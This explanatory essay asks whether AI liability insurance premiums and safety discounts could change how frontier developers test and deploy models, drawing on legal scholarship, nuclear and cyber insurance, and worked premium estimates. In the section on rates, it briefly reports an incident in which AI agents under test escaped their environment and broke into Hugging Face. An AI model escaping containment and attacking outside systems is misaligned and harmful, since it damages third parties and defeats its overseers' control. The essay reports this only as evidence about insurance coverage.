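# Whether insurance premiums could be large enough to change what frontier AI developers do

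## How an insurance premium could affect a developer's choices

A company with liability insurance pays an insurer a fixed sum each year, the premium, and in return the insurer pays the damages the company owes for harming others. Hospitals, carmakers and builders buy it, and so do at least some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them). Insurers usually charge more to customers they expect to cost them more, so some legal scholars and insurance firms have proposed insurance as a way to make AI developers more careful. A developer that tested its models better, or released them more slowly, would pay a smaller premium. Whether this would work depends largely on the size of the saving, because a few million dollars is unlikely to change a decision worth billions.

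AI developers already face real liabilities. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, and the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT have sued OpenAI, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026). The briefing also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover for emerging AI risks as its litigation might require, and adds that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead.

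### What a policy pays and what goes into its price

A policy's limit is the most the insurer will pay, and its rate is the premium divided by the limit. A policy usually also has a deductible, which is the amount of any loss that the customer pays before the insurer does, and exclusions, which are kinds of loss the insurer doesn't cover. Some insurers now exclude certain AI-related incidents from their ordinary policies.

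A hypothetical policy has a limit of $2 billion, a deductible of $100 million and a rate of 10% of the limit, so the premium is $200 million a year. If a court orders the developer to pay $500 million, the developer pays the first $100 million and the insurer pays the other $400 million. If the award is $5 billion, the insurer pays its $2 billion limit and the developer pays the remaining $3 billion.

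The $200 million might come mostly from four things. The first is the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. Economic models often assume that a premium is "actuarially fair", meaning equal to the expected loss, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the theory, does the same. Real premiums also have to cover the insurer's expenses, such as brokers' commissions and the handling of claims. The third part is the cost of capital, which is the return investors expect on the money they supply to the insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that European Union rules require an insurer to hold enough of this money to survive a year of reasonably foreseeable risks with 99.5% confidence. Finally, insurers add a margin when they are unsure of the odds, because the insurer that wins a customer with the lowest quote may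 be the one that most underestimated the risk.

Suppose the developer has a 4% chance each year of one accident that leads to the $5 billion award. The insurer's expected loss is 4% of $2 billion, or $80 million. Adding $20 million for expenses, $70 million as a 10% return on $700 million of capital, and $30 million for uncertainty brings the premium to $200 million. If the developer adopts a safety measure that halves the chance of the accident, the insurer's expected loss falls by $40 million. If the insurer passes on exactly that saving, the premium falls by 20%, to $160 million. The safety discount is the difference between the premium without the measure and the premium with it, here $40 million. These inputs are assumptions chosen for their round numbers. In this example, a 50% cut in risk produces only a 20% discount because more than half of the original premium covers things other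 than the expected loss.

### The claim that insurers regulate

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two law professors, argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers already set and monitor safety standards in several fields, and could sometimes do it better than government. In the shorter version that the Cato Institute published, they reason that an insurer profits from preventing accidents because it keeps the premiums it doesn't pay out in claims. An insurer that spots a cheap precaution can also require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and take customers from its competitors. Premiums that vary with risk then work much like a tax on carelessness, because customers take the precautions that cost less than the discount they bring. One of their examples is Lojack, a transmitter that makes a stolen car easier to recover, for which car insurers often took 20% off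 the premium. The discount in the invented policy is the same size, but an insurer can check for a transmitter far more easily than it can check how well a developer has tested a model.

The doubters include Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who call this claim the "regulation thesis". Trout lists evidence for their view, such as insurers that underpriced risk to gain market share, failed to coordinate with one another, or even encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. Insurance also gives customers less reason to avoid losses, which economists call moral hazard, so much of what insurers do for safety may only repair a problem that insurance created. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) extends the doubt to AI, using cyber insurance as a precedent. Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires that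 often missed the technical detail, and they set most premiums by the customer's revenue or industry. Companies that spent more on security often got no reduction.

### Activity, care and the test for adopting a measure

That complaint about cyber insurance concerns only one of the two decisions that a premium can affect. The two are activity, which is how much of something a firm does, and care, which is how cautiously the firm does it. For a driver, activity is the number of miles driven and care is the caution taken on each mile. For a developer, activity includes whether to release a model and to how many people, while care includes testing, security and safeguards.

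The size of the premium can affect how much a developer does. A developer that could avoid the $200 million premium by not releasing a model has to count that sum as a cost of release. If it does release the model, a flat premium doesn't affect how widely it deploys it, because it owes the same amount either way. To limit the scale of deployment, the premium has to grow with deployment. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that even crude premiums, set by things like company size and deployment scale, do this well enough to discourage excess activity. If he is right, the pricing that disappointed Schwarcz and Wolff would still give an AI developer a reason to deploy less, though not a reason to test more.

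A reason to test more can come only from the safety discount. What matters for care is how far the premium moves when the developer behaves differently, and a very large premium that never moves is useless for this purpose. But the discount isn't the developer's only gain from a safety measure. It also has less to fear from the part of a loss that the insurer won't pay, and there may be other benefits, such as customers who prefer a reliable product. A developer that looks only at its own interest therefore adopts a measure if:

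*safety discount + fall in its own uninsured expected loss + other gains ≥ cost of the measure in money and delay*

This is a version of a condition in Shavell, where a single precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the fall in the accident's probability. The version here divides that saving between the insurer and the developer and adds the other gains. In the invented example, the measure cuts the yearly chance of the accident from 4% to 2% and earns a $40 million discount. It also makes the developer two percentage points less likely to have to pay its own $3 billion share of the award, which is worth another $60 million. Leaving other gains aside, the developer will pay up to $100 million a year for the measure.

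"Loss" here means the damages a court would order, which can be much less than the harm. Under the negligence rule, the usual one for accidents, a firm that has met the court's standard of care owes nothing. Trout expects insurers to offer little reward for care well above that standard, since they would be paying to prevent harm they wouldn't have to cover. The example assumes that the developer is liable for the full $5 billion, which makes the discount look larger than it would be if liability were more limited.

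### What insurance adds to liability that already exists

Without insurance, the developer would have to pay the whole $5 billion award itself. The measure would still make the award two percentage points less likely, which would reduce the developer's expected loss by $100 million (2% of $5 billion). The developer would therefore be willing to pay the same amount for the measure as it would with insurance.

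This is the baseline problem, and it isn't an accident of the numbers. Shavell sets it out with three quantities: *x*, what a firm spends on care; *h*, the harm if an accident happens; and *p(x)*, the chance of the accident, which falls as *x* rises. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes chooses *x* to make *x + p(x)h* as small as possible. Give it full insurance from an insurer that can observe its care, and it pays a premium of *p(x)h* in place of the damages. The sum it wants to minimise is still *x + p(x)h*, so it chooses the same *x*. The premium has replaced an incentive that was already there. (If the firm dislikes risk it is better off, which is a perfectly good reason to buy insurance, but it isn't any safer.)

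A developer has less incentive to take care when the insurer cannot observe how much care it takes, because the premium no longer responds to safety measures. The developer then benefits from those measures only through the share of losses it has not insured. In Shavell's model, firms in this situation usually buy partial cover and keep some of the risk, which preserves part of the incentive.

So a premium can improve on liability only where the firm's incentives are already distorted. The table shows several such cases under the same assumptions and leaves out other gains. The overconfident developer believes the measure would cut the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%, while its insurer believes it would cut it from 4% to 2%.

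| Developer | Safety discount | Fall in own uninsured expected loss, as the developer sees it | Most it would pay for the measure each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent and well informed, no insurance | none | $100 million | $100 million |
| The same, with a risk-rated premium | $40 million | $60 million | $100 million |
| The same, with a premium that ignores care | none | $60 million | $60 million |
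| Has only $1 billion to lose, no insurance | none | $20 million | $20 million |
| The same, with a risk-rated premium | $40 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| Solvent but overconfident, no insurance | none | $25 million | $25 million |
| The same, with a risk-rated premium | $40 million | $15 million | $55 million |

The developer with only $1 billion to lose is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay what it might owe, so most of a $5 billion award is no threat to it. Insurance would triple what it spends on the measure, but buying the policy would be foolish. The policy costs $200 million and would still leave the developer bankrupt after the accident, while its own expected loss is only 4% of $1 billion, or $40 million a year. This explains the interest in an insurance mandate, a law that requires firms to hold a stated kind and amount of cover. Trout points to environmental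 liability, where empirical studies find strong evidence that judgment-proof firms take too little care, and where Judson Boomhower's work on drilling companies suggests that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

It is less clear how much of this applies to frontier developers. Trout finds little sign that the major ones are judgment-proof in the ordinary sense. But his later essay warns that a large enough catastrophe, or a collapse in investors' confidence, would leave them unable to pay. Both can be true, since a firm that can absorb a $5 billion award may still be judgment-proof against a $500 billion one.

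An overconfident developer is also unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily. If it puts the chance of the accident at 1%, it will think a $200 million premium buys cover worth only $20 million, and it will decline unless someone requires it to buy. Insurance can help here only if the insurer's estimate is more accurate than the developer's. Trout cites nuclear power as evidence that it may be. In the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. Trout says the insurers were within the right order of magnitude. But this is only one industry, and its risks are easier to estimate than AI's because reactor designs don't change every few months.

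A premium's effect on short-sighted managers is more straightforward. A 4% annual risk means one accident in 25 years on average, so a manager who stays for five years has a more than 80% chance of seeing no accident, but the developer has to pay the premium every year. Insurance in effect moves part of a distant loss into the current budget, where managers who answer to investors every quarter have to consider it.

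Premiums are less suited to countering pressure from rivals. Trout concedes that if a developer skimps on care to be first to market, actuarially fair premiums would not change its trade-off. He expects insurers to help in other ways, such as paying for safety research or refusing to cover firms that fall below a minimum standard. Shortage of money can reduce care further. In a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that Trout discusses, a firm more likely to fail from poor profits than from a lawsuit takes even less care than its limited assets alone would suggest. Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance would do much for such a firm. Trout disagrees, but he accepts that the premium's effect is uncertain, since large regular payments could strain the business while the cover made a sudden loss easier to survive.

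Trout, who works for a company that helps insurers price AI risk (it did not fund the research), combines these effects in a general model. The model starts with the care a firm would take if liability worked perfectly, then subtracts the reductions caused by thin assets, short horizons, overconfidence and competition to get the care it takes without insurance. Buying a policy reduces care through moral hazard, more so the higher the limit, while anything the insurer does to encourage care increases it. If the increase is larger, Trout calls the result a net regulatory effect. Price can't produce one for the solvent, well-informed developer in the table, because the policy removes $40 million of incentive and an accurate discount restores the same amount. For the other two developers, the discount adds more incentive than the policy removes.

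Trout uses the model to sort cases and does not estimate the size of either push. The adoption test does set an upper bound on how much price alone can add to a developer's willingness to pay for a safety measure. Buying insurance can't increase the loss that the developer would bear itself, so the bound is the safety discount, which is $40 million a year in the invented policy.

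## Estimating the premium a frontier developer would pay

Journalists have reported how much insurance some AI developers hold, but not what they pay for it, so the premium has to be estimated. The method is to choose a policy limit and a rate and multiply them. A poor choice of rate can make the answer wrong by a factor of a hundred. The last step is to check that some insurer would sell that much cover, since a premium for a policy nobody sells can't affect anyone's behaviour.

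### Choosing a limit

OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. Another person told the newspaper that the figure was significantly lower. Bipasha Dey, who summarised the story for Reuters, writes that the agency could not verify it. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) repeats the $300 million figure from the same Financial Times story, so it isn't independent confirmation.

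The market still looked small a year later. Munich Re, which mostly insures other insurers, offers a policy that covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times also published in October 2026 as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. In the same report, George Lewin-Smith, the chief executive of the British AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that cover on that scale does not exist.

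Lewin-Smith hopes to fill this gap, so he has a reason to describe it as large. But two big insurance brokers, which would earn money by arranging such cover if they could find it, also say there is too little. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers lacked the capacity to cover companies that provide models. Nick Studer of Marsh said much the same in 2026 about the risks of the AI boom in general, though he added that this was changing.

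Newer products mostly serve other customers. Cowbell, which also sells cyber insurance, has announced an AI liability policy that becomes available on January 1, 2027. It is for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, according to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

A policy's headline limit can also overstate what the insurer would pay after a single accident. Trout points out that policies usually limit each claim to far less than the total for the year. In his example, a technology company with a $5 million per-claim limit suffers a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits. The insurer pays no more than $5 million, because all 50 suits come from the same breach.

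These limits are small compared with the losses developers might face. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was five times the higher figure for OpenAI's cover. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for the settlement, and that the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses with no maximum. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers' potential liabilities run to tens, and perhaps hundreds, of billions of dollars. A developer may still want a policy that covers far less than this, because it shows investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the risk and will bear some of it.

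This leaves four limits worth pricing. The first two, Munich Re's $50 million and OpenAI's disputed $300 million, come from the current market. The third is $2 billion, which Trout suggests the law should require the leading developers to carry. The fourth is $20 billion, which he thinks is about the most commercial insurers could provide to any one company.

### Choosing a rate

According to Trout, cyber insurance, which pays for hacks and data breaches, typically costs 0.05–0.5% of the policy's limit, and occasionally ten times as much for very large and complex customers. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which pays when a supplier's faulty product or advice costs someone money, typically costs 0.3–3%. For catastrophic AI risks, he expects insurers to charge about 6–10% on a limit of up to a few hundred million dollars. He assumes an average of 2–3% across all American property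 and casualty insurance, which includes most business liability cover.

The 6–10% range matters most here, and it has the weakest support. It comes from Trout's conversations with insurers about cover that the law might one day require, not from policies anyone has sold. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is an AI insurer backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market, and it would presumably gain from the mandate he recommends. The range could still be right, but it is best treated as an informed guess.

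The lower rates come from a real market, but they are a poor guide here because the policies behind them mostly wouldn't pay for the accidents in question. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, uses the incident to examine who could claim. The victim's cyber policy might well pay. The developer's own cyber policy would not automatically cover its agent's attack on somebody else. Its errors-and-omissions policy might, but usually only if the claimant alleges that the developer itself did something wrong, which can be hard to establish when the software acted on its own.

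Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer that pays 0.5% is therefore buying cover that leaves out many of the worst accidents.

Insurers had also filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 American states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some policies written specifically for AI cover only a model that the customer has declared in advance, used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. The black-box exclusion could rule out nearly everything a frontier developer makes, since nobody can yet fully explain how frontier models reach their outputs.

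Catastrophic cover would cost more even if the chance of a claim were the same, and the parts of the premium show why. With each part as a percentage of the limit:

*rate = expected loss + expenses + (capital held × return on that capital) + margin for uncertainty*

For the invented $2 billion policy, this is 4% + 1% + (35% × 10%) + 1.5%, or 10%. A cyber insurer has many customers who rarely all claim in the same year, so it can hold little capital for each. An insurer of frontier developers has few possible customers, so it can't spread the risk this way. If it had to hold the full $2 billion for one policy, the cost of capital would rise from 3.5% to 10% of the limit and the rate to 16.5%, or $330 million a year.

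An insurer's quoted rate is a poor guide to how much danger it sees. Under the same formula, an insurer that put the expected loss at only 1% of the limit, and added half a percentage point for uncertainty, would still charge 6% of the limit. That is 60% of the premium in the invented policy, for an expected loss only a quarter as large.

Insurers normally estimate the expected loss from past claims. AI developers have had few claims, so insurers have to imagine the accidents instead. Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, recommends this approach, called scenario-based pricing, in a study summarised by Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. The insurer lists possible accidents, multiplies the probability of each by its payout, and adds up the results. For example, a 2% chance of paying the full $2 billion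 adds $40 million to the expected loss, and a 10% chance of paying $400 million adds another $40 million. The total is $80 million, or 4% of the $2 billion, as in the invented policy.

The probabilities are the hardest part to estimate. Some insurers run simulated tests to see how often a model makes mistakes, but this is more useful for frequent errors than for rare disasters. Eling examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits and found annual growth of 29.7% to 62.2%, depending on the database. He warns against using these figures as estimates of insured losses, because they partly reflect wider use of AI and more reporting.

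Rates could also change quickly. Trout expects uncertainty to raise early prices and competition to lower them, as insurers sell cheaply to win customers and collect claims data. Cyber insurance followed a similar pattern in the 2010s. Insurers had little history to price from, lost heavily, and then raised premiums and narrowed their cover, according to Semafor. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that market took roughly 20 years to mature. A large loss can change rates more suddenly. Trout notes that affordable terrorism insurance was hard to find after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because insurers had not expected such a loss.

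### Multiplying the limit by the rate

The table applies the low and high ends of each range to the four limits. Every premium in it is arithmetic on Trout's rates.

| Policy limit | Where the limit comes from | At cyber rates (0.05–0.5%) | At technology errors-and-omissions rates (0.3–3%) | At catastrophic AI rates (6–10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Munich Re's policy for AI errors | $25,000–$250,000 | $150,000–$1.5 million | $3 million–$5 million |
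| $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover (disputed) | $150,000–$1.5 million | $900,000–$9 million | $18 million–$30 million |
| $2 billion | Trout's proposed mandate | $1 million–$10 million | $6 million–$60 million | $120 million–$200 million |
| $20 billion | Trout's ceiling for commercial insurance | $10 million–$100 million | $60 million–$600 million | $1.2 billion–$2 billion |

Using the same rates for every limit is a simplification. Small losses are usually more common than enormous ones, so the last billion dollars of a $20 billion policy is less likely to be paid out than the first and should cost less. But capital gets scarcer as the limit rises, and insurers may demand a higher return for committing so much of it to one customer. Trout's 6–10% applies only to limits of a few hundred million dollars, so the two largest premiums in that column are extrapolations.

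Based on the table, the premium for OpenAI's actual policy may be between $150,000 and $30 million a year. The lower part of that range seems more likely, since ordinary policies exclude many catastrophes and the limit may be well below $300 million. Sellers reports that Anthropic has disclosed that its directors' and officers' insurance is becoming more expensive, but that insurance protects executives from personal liability, so its price is weak evidence of what insuring a model would cost.

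The premium for the $2 billion policy ranges from $1 million at the lowest cyber rate to $200 million at the highest catastrophic one. It would seem too small to matter if a frontier developer were priced like an ordinary cyber customer. But the developer could be one of the large, complex customers that pay ten times the usual cyber rate. At 5%, its premium would be $100 million, much closer to Trout's catastrophic range.

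### Checking that anyone sells that much cover

Trout thinks a few insurers that specialise in unusual risks might offer a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover. He expects the market to fail much past $500 million, with too few insurers willing to sell. On his view, only two of the four limits, $50 million and $300 million, would be available, and the second only if insurers would extend that much cover to catastrophes.

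His $20 billion ceiling comes from other industries. The largest single policies he found, for companies such as airlines and operators of nuclear plants, have limits in the low billions. Some companies hold several policies of this size, and he puts the highest total at no more than $20 billion. But insurers have had decades to study aircraft and reactors. They are unlikely to offer an AI developer as much coverage any time soon.

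The insurance industry has enough money for policies of this size. Trout cites a surplus (assets minus liabilities) of about $1.1 trillion for American property and casualty insurers. A $20 billion policy would be less than 2% of that, and a $2 billion policy less than 0.2%. But insurers are unwilling to risk so much on one customer, especially when the same accident could bring in claims from many others.

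Eling gives a reason to expect such claims. Many organisations depend on the same few models, so a single failure could harm companies in several industries at once. An insurer might have to pay a developer's damages and, in the same month, pay the developer's customers under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. Aon estimates that such policies account for more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers now cover. An insurer may therefore have a large exposure to frontier models before it sells a developer a policy.

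Anthropic gives prospective investors a similar warning in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, the company says that any single insurer, and potentially even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. It also calls the market for AI-specific insurance "nascent and evolving" and says it may be unable to get some kinds of cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

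This passage deserves limited weight because companies about to sell shares have good reason to mention everything that could go wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, who notes that such long lists are common. The passage also contains no dollar figure. It supports the idea that some AI disasters are too large to insure, which Trout also accepts, but it doesn't show that a $2 billion policy is impossible.

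Dey reports that OpenAI has discussed insuring itself through a captive, an insurance company that it would own. The premium OpenAI paid its captive would be a poor guide to what an independent insurer would charge, because OpenAI could pay any amount, the money would stay within the group until a claim arose, and no outside insurer would have to agree that the price matched the risk.

### The $200 million premium

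The running example's premium of $200 million a year comes from a $2 billion limit at a rate of 10%. Trout's proposed mandate would require $2 billion of cover, four times the $500 million beyond which he expects supply to fail. Nobody now sells a frontier developer catastrophic cover on that scale, and a broker would need 40 policies the size of Munich Re's to assemble it.

The 10% rate could be too low or too high. Trout suggests that insurers willing to offer coverage at all might demand more. The rate could be lower if the leading developers set up their own insurer and shared any surplus, or if insurers competed for the business before they understood it. Each percentage point changes the $200 million annual premium by $20 million.

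## Estimating the discount a safer developer would earn

The $200 million premium gives a developer a reason to take more care only if doing so earns a discount. To justify that discount, an insurer needs a safety practice it can measure, evidence that the practice lowers claims, and a way to check that the developer follows it.

Some car insurers offer discounts to drivers who let a device record how they drive. Trout cites an American study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, which found that the drivers who accepted tended to be safer already and became 30% safer still under monitoring. A discount for AI developers might also go first to those that were already careful, and paying them for what they would have done anyway adds no safety. The 30% is therefore the relevant figure, because it measures how much drivers improved after accepting.

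Evidence about which safeguards work is much harder to get for frontier AI than for driving. A car insurer can learn from a very large number of drivers whether a habit prevents crashes, but an insurer of frontier developers might have ten customers. Suppose five of them adopt a measure that cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 4% to 2%, and the other five don't. Over 20 years, the insurer should expect about four accidents among the developers without the measure and two among those with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The insurer couldn't learn from claims alone which safeguards work soon enough for the answer to be useful, so it would have to rely on near misses, laboratory tests and engineers' judgment.

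Insurers would also have trouble checking a developer's safety practices. CSIS argues that insurers can't see which AI models their customers use, how the customers govern them, or whether the controls they claim are real. It cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, which found that generative AI fails three of the nine criteria in a standard test of insurability and meets five more only with difficulty. CSIS considers the lack of information the most basic failure, because fixing it would make the others easier to fix. Its argument is partly about ordinary businesses that use AI. An insurer of OpenAI would know whose models it was covering, but it couldn't tell from outside whether OpenAI had run a promised test on the version it released or acted on the result.

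### How nuclear insurers rate a reactor

Insurers of nuclear plants also have few customers and very little claims history, yet they charge safer plants less. Trout cites the "engineering rating factor", which American Nuclear Insurers uses to adjust a plant's premium according to how well the plant performs. The NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, describes this insurer as the only pool that writes nuclear liability insurance in the United States.

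The pool's own engineers inspect plants in person, collect information for setting premiums, and recommend ways to make accidents less likely or less harmful, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*. Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the pool shares its inspection reports and recommendations with the plants. The engineers can also draw on inspections of the same plants by the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body.

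*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress that a contractor wrote for the NRC, describes how the pool's underwriters price a reactor's insurance. They consider the reactor's type, use, size, location and containment, and its operating history, including radioactive releases, regulatory performance and abnormal events. They compare that history with those of all the other reactors they insure, then apply a credit or a charge.

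Most of the variation in nuclear premiums has little to do with how carefully operators run their plants. Size and location usually vary most and have the greatest effect on the price, because a large reactor near a city could do more damage than a small one in the countryside. Once a plant is built, its operator can't do much about either. It can improve its operating history, but the pool grades plants against each other, so an operator that improves no faster than the rest might not earn a larger credit.

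Arceneaux and colleagues describe the credits and charges but not their size. They do give the premiums, which cap what a credit could be worth. The table applies two assumed credits to the average premiums for 2019, when each policy covered up to $450 million.

| Reactors at the site | Average premium, 2019 | Value of an assumed 20% credit | Value of an assumed 50% credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $987,000 | $197,400 | $493,500 |
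| Two | $1.5 million | $300,000 | $750,000 |
| Three | $1.9 million | $380,000 | $950,000 |

Even a 100% credit would save the average one-reactor plant less than $1 million a year. The real saving may be smaller than the table shows, because the pool refunds up to 75% of premiums based on the whole industry's claims record. If every plant got 75% of its premium back, a 20% credit would be worth only about $49,000 to the average one-reactor plant. The refund could be worth up to $740,000 to the same plant, so the industry's record may affect the plant's costs more than its own record does. Operators therefore have a reason to care about one another's safety, but each has only a small influence on the industry's record.

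The pool doesn't always adjust premiums for individual performance. For a separate policy that covers claims by nuclear workers, it charged a flat $67,000 per reactor in 2019 because, according to Arceneaux and colleagues, it had no clearly identifiable factors to distinguish workers' claims at one site from those at another. An AI insurer that had no such factors to distinguish developers would probably charge a flat premium too.

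Nuclear insurance shows that an insurer can offer individual discounts without many past claims. It is weaker evidence that the discounts make plants safer. The pool contributed much of the report's discussion of insurance, and it has an interest in presenting its ratings as fair. After more than 60 years, there are too few losses to test whether the reactors with the best ratings are the safest. The NRC can also shut down an operator, which gives the operator a stronger reason to be careful than a saving of $197,400 does.

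The percentages would carry over to AI more easily than the dollar amounts. A one-reactor plant pays a premium of about 0.22% of its policy limit, while the developer in the running example pays 10% of a limit more than four times as large. A 20% discount would therefore be worth about 200 times as much to the developer as to the plant.

### Fuel tanks and the effect of risk-based prices

Better evidence that discounts can change behaviour comes from filling stations. Their underground tanks sometimes leak fuel and contaminate water supplies. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied these leaks in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), using 14 years of records on individual sites.

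Michigan once had a public fund that paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks and did not charge owners more for riskier tanks. The state ended the fund in the mid-1990s, and owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for tanks that were more likely to leak. Yin, Kunreuther and White compared the change in Michigan's leaks with the change at sites in the same region whose owners could still rely on a public fund. Tanks were improving in many places at the time, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all of that improvement to insurers.

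They found that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%. Over eight years, Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks and over $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm, or roughly $130,000 per leak. Owners responded to the new prices by closing or replacing the tanks most likely to leak.

The study comes close to isolating the effect of a safety discount, since owners had cover both before and after the change and the main difference was whether its price depended on risk. But private insurers could also refuse to cover a bad tank, so pricing may not explain the whole effect. Some of the fall also came from owners closing tanks, so it reflects reduced activity as well as greater care.

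The effect on frontier developers is likely to be weaker, for two reasons. First, an insurer can find out how old a tank is and what it is made of, and thousands of leaks had shown which tanks were dangerous, but nobody has comparable records for AI safeguards. Second, many tank owners ran small businesses with little spare cash, so a higher premium was a serious expense and a $130,000 cleanup could be a disaster. A company that can raise billions of dollars from investors has much less reason to reorganise its work to save on insurance.

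### Why cyber insurers priced mostly by size

Cyber insurance, which is closer to AI in its subject matter, has a poor record on discounts. Cyber insurers set most premiums by revenue or industry and often gave no reduction for better security (see the first section). Schwarcz and Wolff trace this to several failures, each of which deprived insurers of something they need to offer a discount.

Companies did not have to report most cyberattacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. State laws did require them to disclose breaches of personal data, so early cyber policies mostly covered just those breaches. Insurers later built up their own claims records, but attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

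To learn whether a safeguard works, an insurer has to know which customers had it when they were attacked. Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers often lacked this information, partly because the lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes didn't want it written down, in case it came up in a later lawsuit. Insurers demanded familiar protections such as firewalls and encryption without good evidence of which ones worked best.

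Better inspections would have helped cyber insurers, but brokers and customers wanted a quick application, and an insurer that asked for a detailed technical review risked losing the business to a competitor that asked for only a questionnaire. Ben-Shahar and Logue expect competition to push insurers towards rewarding safety, but in cyber insurance it also discouraged them from finding out which customers were safe.

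Trout accepts that pricing each AI developer's technology will be a serious challenge, but points out that cyber insurers have usually priced their market as a whole quite well. He measures this by the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Insurers typically aim for 40–60%. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet the cyber insurance industry's loss ratio was only 32.4%. He attributes the bad years of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which insurers had failed to anticipate. He also concedes that good overall results are weak evidence that insurers charged each customer the right price, and that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes contributed to those results.

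The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. An insurer can predict its customers' total claims without knowing which of them are careless. It can stay profitable that way for years, but its premiums will give customers no reason to improve.

A low loss ratio also limits the discount that even a well-informed insurer could afford. If claims equal 32.4% of premiums, a customer that halves its expected claims saves the insurer only about 16% of that customer's premium.

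Trout's main reply is that crude prices can still restrain activity. He thinks this would be valuable because competition may be leading developers to deploy models faster and more widely than is good for society. Suppose the $200 million premium were proportional to the number of users. A developer that served half as many would save $100 million, two and a half times the $40 million safety discount, but the lost income from those users would weaken the incentive. The developer would also pay as much for harmless uses as for dangerous ones, so the premium would give it no reason to switch from dangerous uses to harmless ones.

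An insurer could learn more about a frontier developer than it ever did about most cyber customers. Trout expects insurers to make more effort when a customer is large and the possible loss is catastrophic, because they can't afford to wait for claims to teach them. The arithmetic supports him. A team of evaluators that costs $5 million a year would use up 2.5% of a $200 million premium, whereas no insurer could spend that much on a small business that pays $50,000. (Insurers can also refuse to cover a developer that lacks a particular safeguard, which doesn't require them to put a price on it.)

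Spending more on assessment wouldn't give an insurer knowledge that no one has yet. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on how to make AI systems safer beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency and testing, and Trout acknowledges that nearly all the relevant experts work in the AI industry. An evaluation of an AI model may also be out of date when the developer releases the next one, so the insurer would have to keep paying for new tests, whereas a car's crash record can stay informative for years.

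Insurers might also give discounts for measures that don't improve safety. A liability insurer loses money when its customer has to pay damages, and the customer can reduce that risk by preventing harm or by becoming harder to sue. Schwarcz and Wolff worry that AI insurers would encourage symbolic safeguards that look good in court. An insurer might have good evidence that such a safeguard lowers claims and be justified in offering a discount for it, even though it does nothing for safety. Trout calls this the most severe way that regulation by insurance can fail. He thinks clearer and stricter liability would help, because a developer with fewer legal defences has more reason to prevent accidents.

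### What AI insurers test today

A few companies are trying to do better than a questionnaire. A post published by the Institute for Law & AI names the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch as start-ups competing to help insurers price AI risk. (The author works for the first of these.)

Armilla evaluates a customer's model before insuring it. Coverage it launched through Lloyd's in 2025 can pay out if the model later performs much worse than it did at the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with audits against AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents. The audits include attempts to make an agent misbehave. These tests give an insurer something to measure and a way to check it, which cyber insurers often lacked.

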